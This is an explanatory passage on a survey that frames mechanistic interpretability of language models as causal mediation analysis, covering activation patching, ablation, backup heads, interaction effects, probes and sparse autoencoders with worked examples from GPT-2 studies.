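# "The Quest for the Right Mediator": causal mediation as a framework for interpretability

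## What the survey argues and the causal ideas behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers record the numbers a network computes between prompt and answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. They differ over which numbers to change. Some change one at a time, some replace the whole output of a larger component, and some alter a pattern across thousands of numbers. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues argue that this choice of unit determines what kind of finding a study can produce, and that a survey should therefore sort studies by the unit they intervene on rather than by their method. They call the unit a mediator, meaning an internal part of a network through which an input affects the output and on which a researcher can intervene.

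The survey has thirteen authors. The first is Aaron Mueller of Boston University, and seven others give Northeastern University as their affiliation: David Bau, Millicent Li, Koyena Pal, Nikhil Prakash, Can Rager, Arnab Sen Sharma and Eric Todd. The remaining five are Jannik Brinkmann (University of Mannheim), Samuel Marks (Anthropic), Aruna Sankaranarayanan (MIT), Jiuding Sun (Stanford) and Yonatan Belinkov (Technion). The group posted a first version in August 2024, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published a much revised one in March 2026. (Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe, who led a 2025 benchmark together with Mueller, are not among the survey's authors.)

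The survey opens with the example of a language model that refuses a request. The request may have caused the refusal through an internal representation of toxicity, or through a representation of something that merely tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but a model that responds to toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well on new requests. Telling the two cases apart requires examining what happens inside the model between prompt and answer.

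Earlier surveys of interpretability grouped studies by method. A common division separated circuit analysis, where researchers look for the set of connected components that carries out one task, from work that matches internal representations to concepts a human has proposed. Mueller and colleagues object that studies in both categories may use the same components and so share the same weaknesses. Sorting by method also doesn't settle whether someone looking for a circuit should build it from neurons, attention heads, or groups of these. The available software can influence that choice. TransformerLens, a library for examining transformers, gives easy access to neurons, heads and layers, whereas pyvene was designed with subspaces that mix many neurons in mind.

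### The parts of a transformer

Most studies in the survey concern transformer language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have often studied, has 12 layers.

A layer typically contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention block moves information between token positions. In "The nurse said that", for example, it can let the vector at "that" carry information about "nurse". The block has several attention heads that run in parallel, each computing its own weighting over the tokens and its own output. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the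 vector at each position. Researchers call this running sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into a probability for every possible next token.

Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of any of these vectors, though many writers reserve it for the units inside an MLP. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input.

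### From counterfactuals to measured effects

The framework rests on the counterfactual idea that a cause makes what happens different from what would have happened without it. Lewis (1973) defined causal dependence in these terms in *Causation*. An event *e* causally depends on a separate event *c* when two conditionals hold: if *c* had occurred, *e* would have occurred, and if *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred. When both events did occur, the first conditional is automatically true, so *e* depends on *c* if and only if the second is true.

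Lewis did not identify causation with dependence, and his reason bears on neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it with two assassins. Both take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him; B sees A pull the trigger and holds fire. Had A not taken aim, B would have shot instead, so the death does not depend on A's aim, and yet A's aim caused it. Lewis's remedy is the causal chain, a sequence of events in which each depends on the one before. A's bullet in mid-flight depends on A's aim. The death depends on the bullet, since by that time B has already held back. A's aim therefore counts as a cause by way of the bullet. (Mueller and colleagues credit the chain to Lewis's writing of 1986, but it is already in the 1973 paper.)

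Similarly, when a researcher disables one attention head, others sometimes compensate. In those cases, a test that measures only the final answer will understate the disabled head's contribution.

Lewis's dependence either holds or does not, so ranking 144 attention heads requires a measure of how much each one matters. That measure came from statistics, where Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001 defined direct and indirect effects as measurable quantities. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) retell Pearl's example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the part that runs through the aspirin, the mediator, and its direct effect is the rest. In a network, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's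 recovery, and a neuron or head to the aspirin. To measure an indirect effect, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed, sets the mediator to the value it would have had on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes.

A doctor who gives a patient one drug can never observe what another drug would have done to that patient at that moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can avoid this problem when studying a neural network, because they can run the same network on the same sentence repeatedly and change one number each time.

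### From computation graph to mechanism

A causal graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Mueller and colleagues start from the fact that every neural network already has one. Its computation graph, which specifies how each number feeds into later ones, is by definition a complete causal graph of how inputs become outputs. Every part of it can be inspected, but the whole is far too large for anyone to understand. Even GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters.

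In the literature on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause *X* to an effect *Y*. If interpretability researchers adopt that meaning, then explaining a behaviour means finding a smaller graph whose chains lead from the prompt to the answer. Given the components *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ of the computation graph *C*, the researcher decides which to keep as the nodes *V* of a high-level graph *H* and, if the study goes that far, which edges *E* to keep between them. Each node kept is a mediator. Mueller and colleagues equate the algorithm that a model uses for a task with the graph *H* for that task. Researchers call a subgraph of the network itself a circuit when they propose it as the mechanism for one task. Many studies list important components without establishing the edges, and Mueller and colleagues treat such a list as a graph with every connection that the order of computation allows.

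Treating the entire computation graph as one node would satisfy this definition, but it would account for everything without explaining any of it. The goal in "The Quest for the Right Mediator" is therefore to capture the most general effects with the fewest *non-trivial* causes.

The choice of units matters here because the final graph can contain only the candidates *Z* that researchers chose beforehand, whether layers, heads, neurons or weighted mixtures of neurons. Suppose a network represents grammatical number as a weighted mixture of forty neurons. A search over single neurons might return forty weak mediators, or none that stand out. Even with a better scoring method, this search could not return the mixture itself.

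The definition also excludes much of the field's work. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, but it too only describes regularities in the activations. The findings from both methods are correlational until researchers intervene on what they have found and the output changes as expected. LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, does involve interventions, but only on the input, not on the network's internals.

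Mueller and colleagues keep probes and autoencoders within mechanistic interpretability, which a footnote defines broadly enough to include any study that aims to understand, explain or modify behaviour through internal components. This definition is in tension with the main text, where they say they view the field as equivalent to extracting causal graphs. The main-text statement reads better as a proposal about what researchers should aim for, and they defend it as one, saying that the causal definition makes the main task more precise. Correlational methods remain useful under this proposal because they can supply candidates for an intervention to confirm or reject.

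### A history of changing units

"The Quest for the Right Mediator" uses the same idea to tell the history of the field, starting in 1986. That year Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the backpropagation algorithm for training neural networks and checked what a small network had learned by reading its weights and activations one by one. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability. Through the early 2000s, researchers kept extracting rules from individual neurons and weights. Later they used automatic procedures that produced rule lists or decision trees, often after pruning the network to make it manageable. As networks grew, the rules became too many to read. Visualisation became the main approach in the 2000s, and after 2012, when large pre-trained networks became widely available, researchers relied on saliency maps and other quick correlational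 tools.

Transformers arrived in 2017, and their success created a demand for explanations that studying neurons one by one could no longer meet. Researchers turned to probing, usually taking a whole layer's activation vector as the unit. Visualisation and probing changed the methods researchers used at least as much as the units they examined. But doubts about whether probes tracked anything the network used led researchers back to individual components, this time with interventions. By 2018 a few groups were editing activations or forcing neurons on and off.

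*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a 2020 conference paper by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues that their longer article extends, made the approach systematic. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun, here "he", by that of the stereotypical one, "she". In their worked example the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of such a change was mediated by a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it took with "man". They scored neurons this way in five sizes of GPT-2, on 2,873 prompts made from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapped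 "she" for "he", and intervened on the attention weights of each head in turn.

The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten of the 144 heads together matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Intervening on about 4% of the neurons likewise matched the effect of intervening on all the neurons, and most of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Vig and colleagues found no such pattern of heads in a copy of the network with random weights, so the pattern came from training.

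In their longer article, Vig and colleagues report that many heads *reduce* the effect. Ten heads that increase it can therefore match the total for all the heads, which doesn't mean the other 134 have no effect. The concentration among neurons also depended on the contrast. When the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect was spread across the layers. They had traced the route of one particular substitution, which is less than finding where the network stores gender.

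They also found that the direct and indirect effects of the most influential heads added up to roughly the total effect, which they had not expected from a non-linear network.

The heads and neurons in this study are part of the network's architecture. Large models have too many neurons to test each one exactly. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts, and the representation of one concept is often spread over many of them. Much later work has therefore used weighted combinations of neurons, which researchers have to learn with an additional model.

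### What changed between the versions

The first version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) covered neural networks in general. The published version has a new subtitle, *Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis*, and concentrates on language models, although the authors maintain that most of the methods would in theory apply to any network.

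The more important change concerns how to judge success. In 2024 the authors addressed this near the end, in a discussion of benchmarks, where they listed five metrics for circuits and noted that researchers used some of them in contradictory senses. In 2026 they set out criteria before discussing any mediator. They match these criteria to the researcher's goal, whether that is to explain a behaviour, verify a hypothesis about a mechanism, or locate something in order to edit it, so which mediator is "right" now depends on the purpose. For future work, they propose searching for better mediators, building models with inherently interpretable components, developing search methods that scale to larger networks, and creating shared benchmarks.

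## Measuring how much a component contributes to a behaviour

Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect as a formula that compares two runs of a network on the same prompt, using some output measure *m*:

IE = *m*(normal run on *x*) − *m*(run on *x* with the mediator set to *v*′)

Here *x* is the original input and *v*′ is the replacement value. Often *v*′ comes from running the network on a counterfactual input *x*′, a slightly changed prompt that should give a different answer. Researchers call this activation patching. A positive effect means that the mediator's own value was pushing *m* up. (One figure caption in the survey subtracts in the opposite order, so it is worth checking the sign when comparing studies.)

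The survey's example is subject–verb agreement. The original input is "The key", the counterfactual input is "The keys", and *m* is p(is) − p(are), the probability of "is" as the next word minus that of "are". Suppose a researcher examines one neuron and gets the following results, which are invented:

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | p(is) | p(are) | *m* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The key | The key | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
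| The key | The keys | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The keys | The keys | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| The keys | The key | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

The neuron's indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The total effect of changing the prompt, with nothing held fixed, is 0.50 − (−0.45) = 0.95, which cannot be attributed to any particular component. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the prompt but holds the neuron at its "The key" value, so the change can affect the output only through other paths. The direct effect is 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80.

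The direct and indirect effects add up to 1.05, which is 0.10 more than the total effect. The surplus arises because this neuron has a larger effect when the rest of the network is processing "The key" than when it is processing "The keys". The main objection to the method concerns this surplus.

### Choosing the replacement value

"The keys" differs from "The key" only in grammatical number, so patching activations from the first prompt into the second singles out neurons whose response to number affects the verb. This method requires someone to write matched pairs, and how to do so is not obvious for a concept with more than two values. It also misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts. A neuron that marks "key" or "keys" as the subject would score zero, even if the network could not choose a verb without it.

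Some researchers instead add random noise to the mediator's value, scaled to how much that value normally varies. This can reveal a component that matters in any way, but it doesn't isolate a meaningful contrast, and the result depends on the noise.

Others use ablation, which tries to remove whatever information the mediator carries by setting it to zero, to its mean over many inputs, or to its value on a randomly chosen input. Ablation needs no matched pairs and misses fewer relevant components, but it picks up others that have little to do with the question. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make "is" less likely relative to "are" in a sentence about a dog. The neuron reveals nothing general about how the network makes verbs agree, even though the result looks like evidence about grammar.

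Zero is a poor default because it has no special meaning for most components. If a neuron's activation is usually near 5, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input that may never occur normally. The mean is usually safer, but it can fail too. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a combination the network never produces.

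### The cost of testing every component

If the list of candidate mediators is finite, a researcher can measure the indirect effect of each and keep those with the highest. This exhaustive search requires no prior theory of how the network performs the task, but it takes a separate forward pass (one run of the network from prompt to output) for every candidate on every prompt.

Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 passes. The model has 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons at the layer outputs, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections between components at around 10,000. Testing all of these is feasible in a model this small. Larger models have more candidates, and each pass takes more compute.

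Testing every set of components is infeasible, because the 144 heads alone form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore take the highest-scoring individual components, or build a set greedily by adding whichever component helps most at each step, as Vig and colleagues did. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set.

For single components there is a much cheaper approximation, called attribution patching. A backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the slope of *m* with respect to every neuron at once. Multiplying a neuron's slope by the distance between its original value *h* and its replacement value *h*′ estimates the indirect effect:

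IE ≈ (*h* − *h*′) × (slope of *m* at *h*)

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection in a network this way with two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there were.

The attribution patching estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from *h* to *h*′. Suppose *m* = min(*h*, 1), which rises with *h* until *h* reaches 1 and then stays flat, and suppose *h* is 2 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one. The slope at *h* = 2 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change, but *m* falls from 1 to 0. (*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) credits an example of this kind to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan.) Averaging the slope along the path fixes the problem. The slope is 0 between *h* = 2 and *h* = 1, and 1 between *h* = 1 and *h* = 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this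 by the distance of 2 gives the correct drop of 1.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this averaging to circuit discovery in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The averaging takes a few more passes, but the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of components. A straight path can run through long stretches where the sampled slopes are nearly zero, so *EAP-GP* (2025) proposes choosing a path that avoids them.

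It is less clear how much the errors matter in practice. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching and found a fairly weak correlation (*R*² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice the exact values. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits well. They advise using the approximation to discard most of the network and then applying a slower method based on exact patching to what remains.

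Mueller and colleagues list scalable search among the field's open problems. They want more evidence on whether fast approximations identify the right mediators, and a better way than greedy search to find important groups. Finding groups looks harder to automate, because adding up the scores of individual neurons ignores any redundancy between them.

### Redundancy and backup heads

The standard example of redundancy comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should answer "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They measured the logit difference, the score the network assigns to "Mary" minus the score it assigns to "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, and the network scored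 the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pass this information on, so that name-mover heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Previous-token and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Two negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why.

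To disable a head, they replaced its output with its mean output over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Replacing it with zeros had given noisy results. Every original IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved a head's signal that a name was repeated.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They selected eight of these as backup name movers, and suggested that the network had learned to compensate because its training procedure randomly switched units off.

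The researchers also tested whether their circuit was complete by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the whole network, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. Trying every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so they tested only some of them. Random subsets revealed no problem, but a greedy search found subsets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out part of what the network does, even though it is the most thoroughly studied of its kind.

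Mueller relates backup heads to what philosophers of causation call preemption, as when an assassin holds fire because a colleague has already shot. A researcher can look for backup heads by disabling the heads already found and searching again. Overdetermination is harder to detect. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock and both hit a bottle at the same moment, removing either throw changes nothing, so a search that removes one cause at a time finds neither. Mueller recommends injecting a component's activation where it is normally absent as well as removing it where it is present. He also concedes that nobody had yet shown overdetermination of this strict kind in a large language model. Similar components usually add to each other's effects, so each has some measurable effect of its own.

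He also warns that effects don't always carry through a causal chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a head can strongly affect a second head that affects the answer, yet have little effect on the answer itself. If researchers keep only components that change the answer, they can lose the steps that explain an important intermediate result.

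Mueller found such a gap in an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a sparse autoencoder feature that promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing led into that feature. He repeated the search using the feature's activation, instead of the answer, as the measure *m*. He found that features for individual numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

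### Interaction effects

Backup heads suggest that the problem may lie in the measurement itself. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, make that case in full. (Aaron Mueller, the survey's first author, is one of them.) They compare two experiments that researchers often treat as interchangeable. Noising runs the original prompt and inserts the counterfactual value, as in the survey's formula. Denoising runs the counterfactual prompt and restores the original value. In the invented example, noising gives 0.25, while denoising gives −0.30 − (−0.45) = 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure indirect effect, and prove that

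measured effect = pure effect + interaction effect

The interaction effect is the part that depends on the state of the rest of the network. Here it is 0.10, the same surplus as before.

Two toy cases show how much the quantities can differ. Suppose two heads in the same layer both carry a signal on the original prompt and neither does on the counterfactual one, and let *m* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

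If either head alone is enough for the correct answer, patching one of them into the original run changes nothing, because the other head still works, so the measured effect is 0. Restoring one head in the counterfactual run is enough to produce the correct answer, so the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. If the network needs both heads, patching one makes it lose the correct answer and restoring one does not bring the answer back, so the measured effect is 1, the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is +1.

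In a transformer, the residual stream always carries information around the patched component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output non-linearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between the two is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction is zero if the two contributions simply add.

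Closely matched prompts should therefore produce little interaction, and they do. For subject–verb agreement, the rank correlation between heads' measured and pure effects was 0.996 (1 would be perfect agreement). Vig and colleagues swapped only "she" for "he", which also explains why they found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task that requires comparing years.

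The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) has the largest pure effect on IOI of any head in GPT-2 small, at 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so patching gives an effect of only 0.294 and ranks the head twelfth. Four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by patching.

Ranking heads by pure effect does not solve the problem. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by measured effect, but only one of them does by pure effect. The counterfactual prompt contains three different names, so restoring one of these heads there leaves the others with no repetition to detect. Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on the choice of baseline. If a researcher swaps the roles of the two prompts, the survey's formula returns the old pure effect with its sign reversed. The objection therefore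 applies to any single-number summary of a head's importance more than to noising in particular.

Because components interact, ablating a group can also have effects that no list of individual scores would predict. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, when patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been patched, patching them as well *raises* the logit difference by 1.08, so their net effect is then to favour the wrong name.

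Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting interaction effects as a diagnostic, as epidemiologists do, rather than eliminating them. In one study, drinking alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger adults and prevent it in older ones, and an average across ages would have hidden both findings. Similarly, a large interaction indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt or on other heads, and its sign is a clue to the head's role. For a single component, the check requires only the denoising run in addition to the usual one, so there is little reason to skip it.

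However, the sign of the interaction is only a clue. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, yet their effects barely change when the name movers are disabled. L10H2 has a small overall interaction but does behave like a backup, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31. Telling these cases apart still required experiments on groups of heads, and the researchers knew which groups to test only because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit.

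Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to make group search computationally feasible without such a map. While patching one set of components, they can pin others further downstream to their original values so that the pinned components cannot compensate. In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gives the backups a larger effect than the name movers, 0.74 against 0.14. When effects are averaged over many choices of which downstream components to pin, the name movers have the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

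The search program JuntaLearner samples sets of components instead of enumerating them. It measures the effect of patching each whole set, then uses gradients to make components from high-scoring sets more likely to appear in the next sample. It starts with large sets, which can contain both a head and its backup, and gradually shrinks them. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, it was slower than exact patching.

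Starting with large sets improved the results on all three models, but pinning made every score worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning produced circuits that were more specific to their task but less faithful to the network's behaviour.

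## Choosing which parts of the network to study

A researcher can measure the indirect effect of a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron or a learned mixture of neurons. The best choice depends on which of the survey's three goals a study has: explaining a behaviour, verifying a hypothesis, or editing. For each goal, Mueller and colleagues look for a mediator with four properties:

- sparsity: it takes up as little of the network as possible
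- generality: it accounts for the behaviour on the widest range of inputs
- selectivity: it accounts for that behaviour and as little else as possible
- faithfulness: it reproduces what the full network does

These properties often conflict. The whole network is perfectly faithful and general but not at all sparse. Studying only a neuron that detects the word "dog" achieves sparsity but explains little about verbs.

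Researchers measure faithfulness most often. They ablate everything outside the proposed explanation and compute

faithfulness = (*m* with only the explanation intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full network − *m* with everything ablated)

If the logit difference is 4 in the full network, 1 with everything ablated and 3.4 with only the explanation intact, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8. Few researchers measure selectivity. Most assume that a small, faithful set of components will also be selective, but Mueller and colleagues say this still needs checking.

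An explanation must also be understandable to people, and nobody yet knows how to measure that reliably. Understandability matters less when verifying a hypothesis, because the hypothesis already gives each part a meaning. The main requirement then is that intervening on the matching part of the network changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

For editing, the main test is how well the edited model performs. Retraining every parameter might pass that test and still cause side effects, so sparsity and generality remain important. Mueller and colleagues treat faithfulness as automatic here, because a successful edit changes the behaviour. This is a weak sense of faithfulness, since an edit can succeed at a place the network did not previously rely on. They cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that the components with the largest causal effects are not always the best ones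 to edit, so locating a behaviour and editing it may need different units.

### From layers to neurons

The units differ greatly in how many candidates a search has to cover.

| Unit | Candidates in GPT-2 small | Usual search | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer outputs | 12 | Test each one | Contain everything the later layers receive |
| Attention and MLP blocks | 24 | Test each one | Mix many concepts |
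| Attention heads | 144 | Test each one | Often have several roles |
| Neurons at layer outputs | 9,216 | Test each one, or approximate with gradients | Often respond to unrelated concepts |
| Sets of these neurons | 2⁷⁶⁸ − 1 in each layer | Greedy search or a learned mask | Too many to test, and still mix concepts |
| Learned directions and subspaces | Infinitely many | Train a probe, rotation or autoencoder | May not match anything the network uses |

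Each layer's output carries all the information that later layers receive about the prompt. Suppose a researcher runs the network on "The key" but replaces the whole output of layer 6, at every token position, with its values from "The keys". The network then gives exactly the answer it would give to "The keys". The same happens at every other layer, so the experiment cannot show that one layer matters more than another.

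Patching one token position at a time is more informative. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) did this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The final position, where the network predicts the name, did not become important until layers 10 and 11. Layers can therefore help narrow a search and are sometimes precise enough for editing facts, but they are usually too coarse to explain a behaviour.

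Attention heads are useful for studying how a network combines information from different words. However, each head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, which can carry several signals, so patching the whole head can show that it matters but not which signal is responsible.

A neuron has only one value, but that value can be hard to interpret because the neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons.

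A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts this way, as arrows 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2) and C = (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron's value changes with all three. A later layer can detect A by taking the dot product of the activation vector with A, which is 1 when only A is present and −½ when only B or only C is. This works if few concepts are present at once. If all three are, the arrows add to zero and the information is lost.

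Grouping neurons lets researchers intervene on a concept spread over several of them. But in this example both neurons help represent B and C, so patching the pair changes both concepts.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A direction that is not aligned with single neurons is a weighted mixture of them:

*d* = α*h*₁ + β*h*₂ + … + *b*

The activations *h* change with the prompt, while the weights α, β and so on stay fixed. Several such directions form a subspace, which can represent a variable too complex for one direction. To find a subspace, researchers usually need a hypothesis about the variable and pairs of prompts that differ only in its value.

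Training a probe requires only labelled examples, such as toxic and harmless texts. The probe learns a direction that predicts the label from the activations. If toxic texts in the training data mention a certain demographic group more often, the probe may learn to detect the group instead of toxicity. Even a probe that detects toxicity may rely on information that the rest of the network does not use, because the probe is trained only to predict labels, without any test of how the network uses the activations.

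One causal check is to erase the probe's direction from **h** and see whether the behaviour changes. If **w** is that direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces **h** with **h** − (**w**·**h**)**w**. Other directions may carry the same information, so some methods train new probes and repeat the erasure until no linear classifier can recover the concept.

Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. In a network trained on the board game Othello, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represents pieces as "mine" or "my opponent's", so the colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn.

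Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A basic one has two steps:

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**h** − **b**_d) + **b**ₑ)

**ĥ** = *W*_d**f** + **b**_d

The encoder turns the activation vector **h** into a longer vector **f**, using ReLU to set negative entries to zero. The decoder then uses the few entries that remain to compute **ĥ**, an approximation of **h**. Each entry of **f** is a dictionary feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is that feature's direction in the network. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets **b** to make **ĥ** close to **h** while keeping most of **f** at zero. According to Mueller and colleagues, training can take over a day on one A100 processor even for a model with under a billion parameters.

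The autoencoder's basic training objective does not take the network's output into account. A feature can help reconstruct the activations without affecting what the network does next, and the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may matter a great deal. Dictionary features therefore need a causal test, as probes do.

Another useful check is to compare results with those from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

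A circuit can use any of these units as its nodes, so it is not a further type of mediator.

### Do dictionary features affect behaviour?

Mueller and colleagues recommend dictionary features as a starting point for explanation, and cite two studies whose results seem to conflict on how useful these features are. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues removed bias from a model more effectively by ablating dictionary features than by ablating neurons. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that supervised directions worked significantly better than dictionary features for steering a model, which means changing its activations so that its output expresses a concept more or less. One simple supervised method, difference-in-means, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

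The results are compatible because Marks and colleagues compared dictionary features with neurons, while Wu and colleagues compared dictionary features with directions learned from labels. A researcher who already knows the concept and has examples of it has little reason to expect an unsupervised dictionary to do better than a direction learned from labels.

Some of the poor steering may come from choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed an "output score" to identify features useful for steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares it with a filter in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and how it affects the output. The test used 500 AxBench pairs and features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, steering scores were 30.5% higher with the new filter than with the output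 score, and 23.2% higher than with no filter. This implies that steering scores were about 6% lower with the output score than with no filter.

Selecting features by how strongly they correlate with the answer can be much more misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines the directions with the largest coefficients relating activation to the answer's probability. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering. Its sign was wrong in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 50% for random guessing. Picking the largest coefficients favours overestimates, so correlation may be less misleading for a typical feature.

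Munigety found a similar gap with features that respond to particular names. Ablating one such feature lowered the logit difference by 0.7, compared with an average of 3.73 in the intact model. With fifteen ablated at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Accuracy can miss an effect here, since the model can lose much of its preference for the right name and still choose it. But the more selective features also tended to have less causal effect (*r* = −0.56), which the insensitivity of accuracy cannot explain. The experiment covered one small model and 16 names, so the size of the correlation is uncertain.

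Ablation can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that ablating the 50 features ranked most important in GPT-2 raised the model's loss by 0.0966 on average. Many of these features were partly aligned with the direction along which activations vary most. After the researchers excluded every feature with even slight alignment, ablating the new top 50 raised the loss by only 0.0130. Someone who saw only the first result could mistake disruption of this dominant direction for evidence about 50 separate concepts.

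The sign of an intervention also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a dictionary feature pointed in the opposite direction to the concept it matched. Increasing the feature pushed the output below zero, where ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly 0. The feature affected the output only when the researchers decreased it.

### The case for neurons

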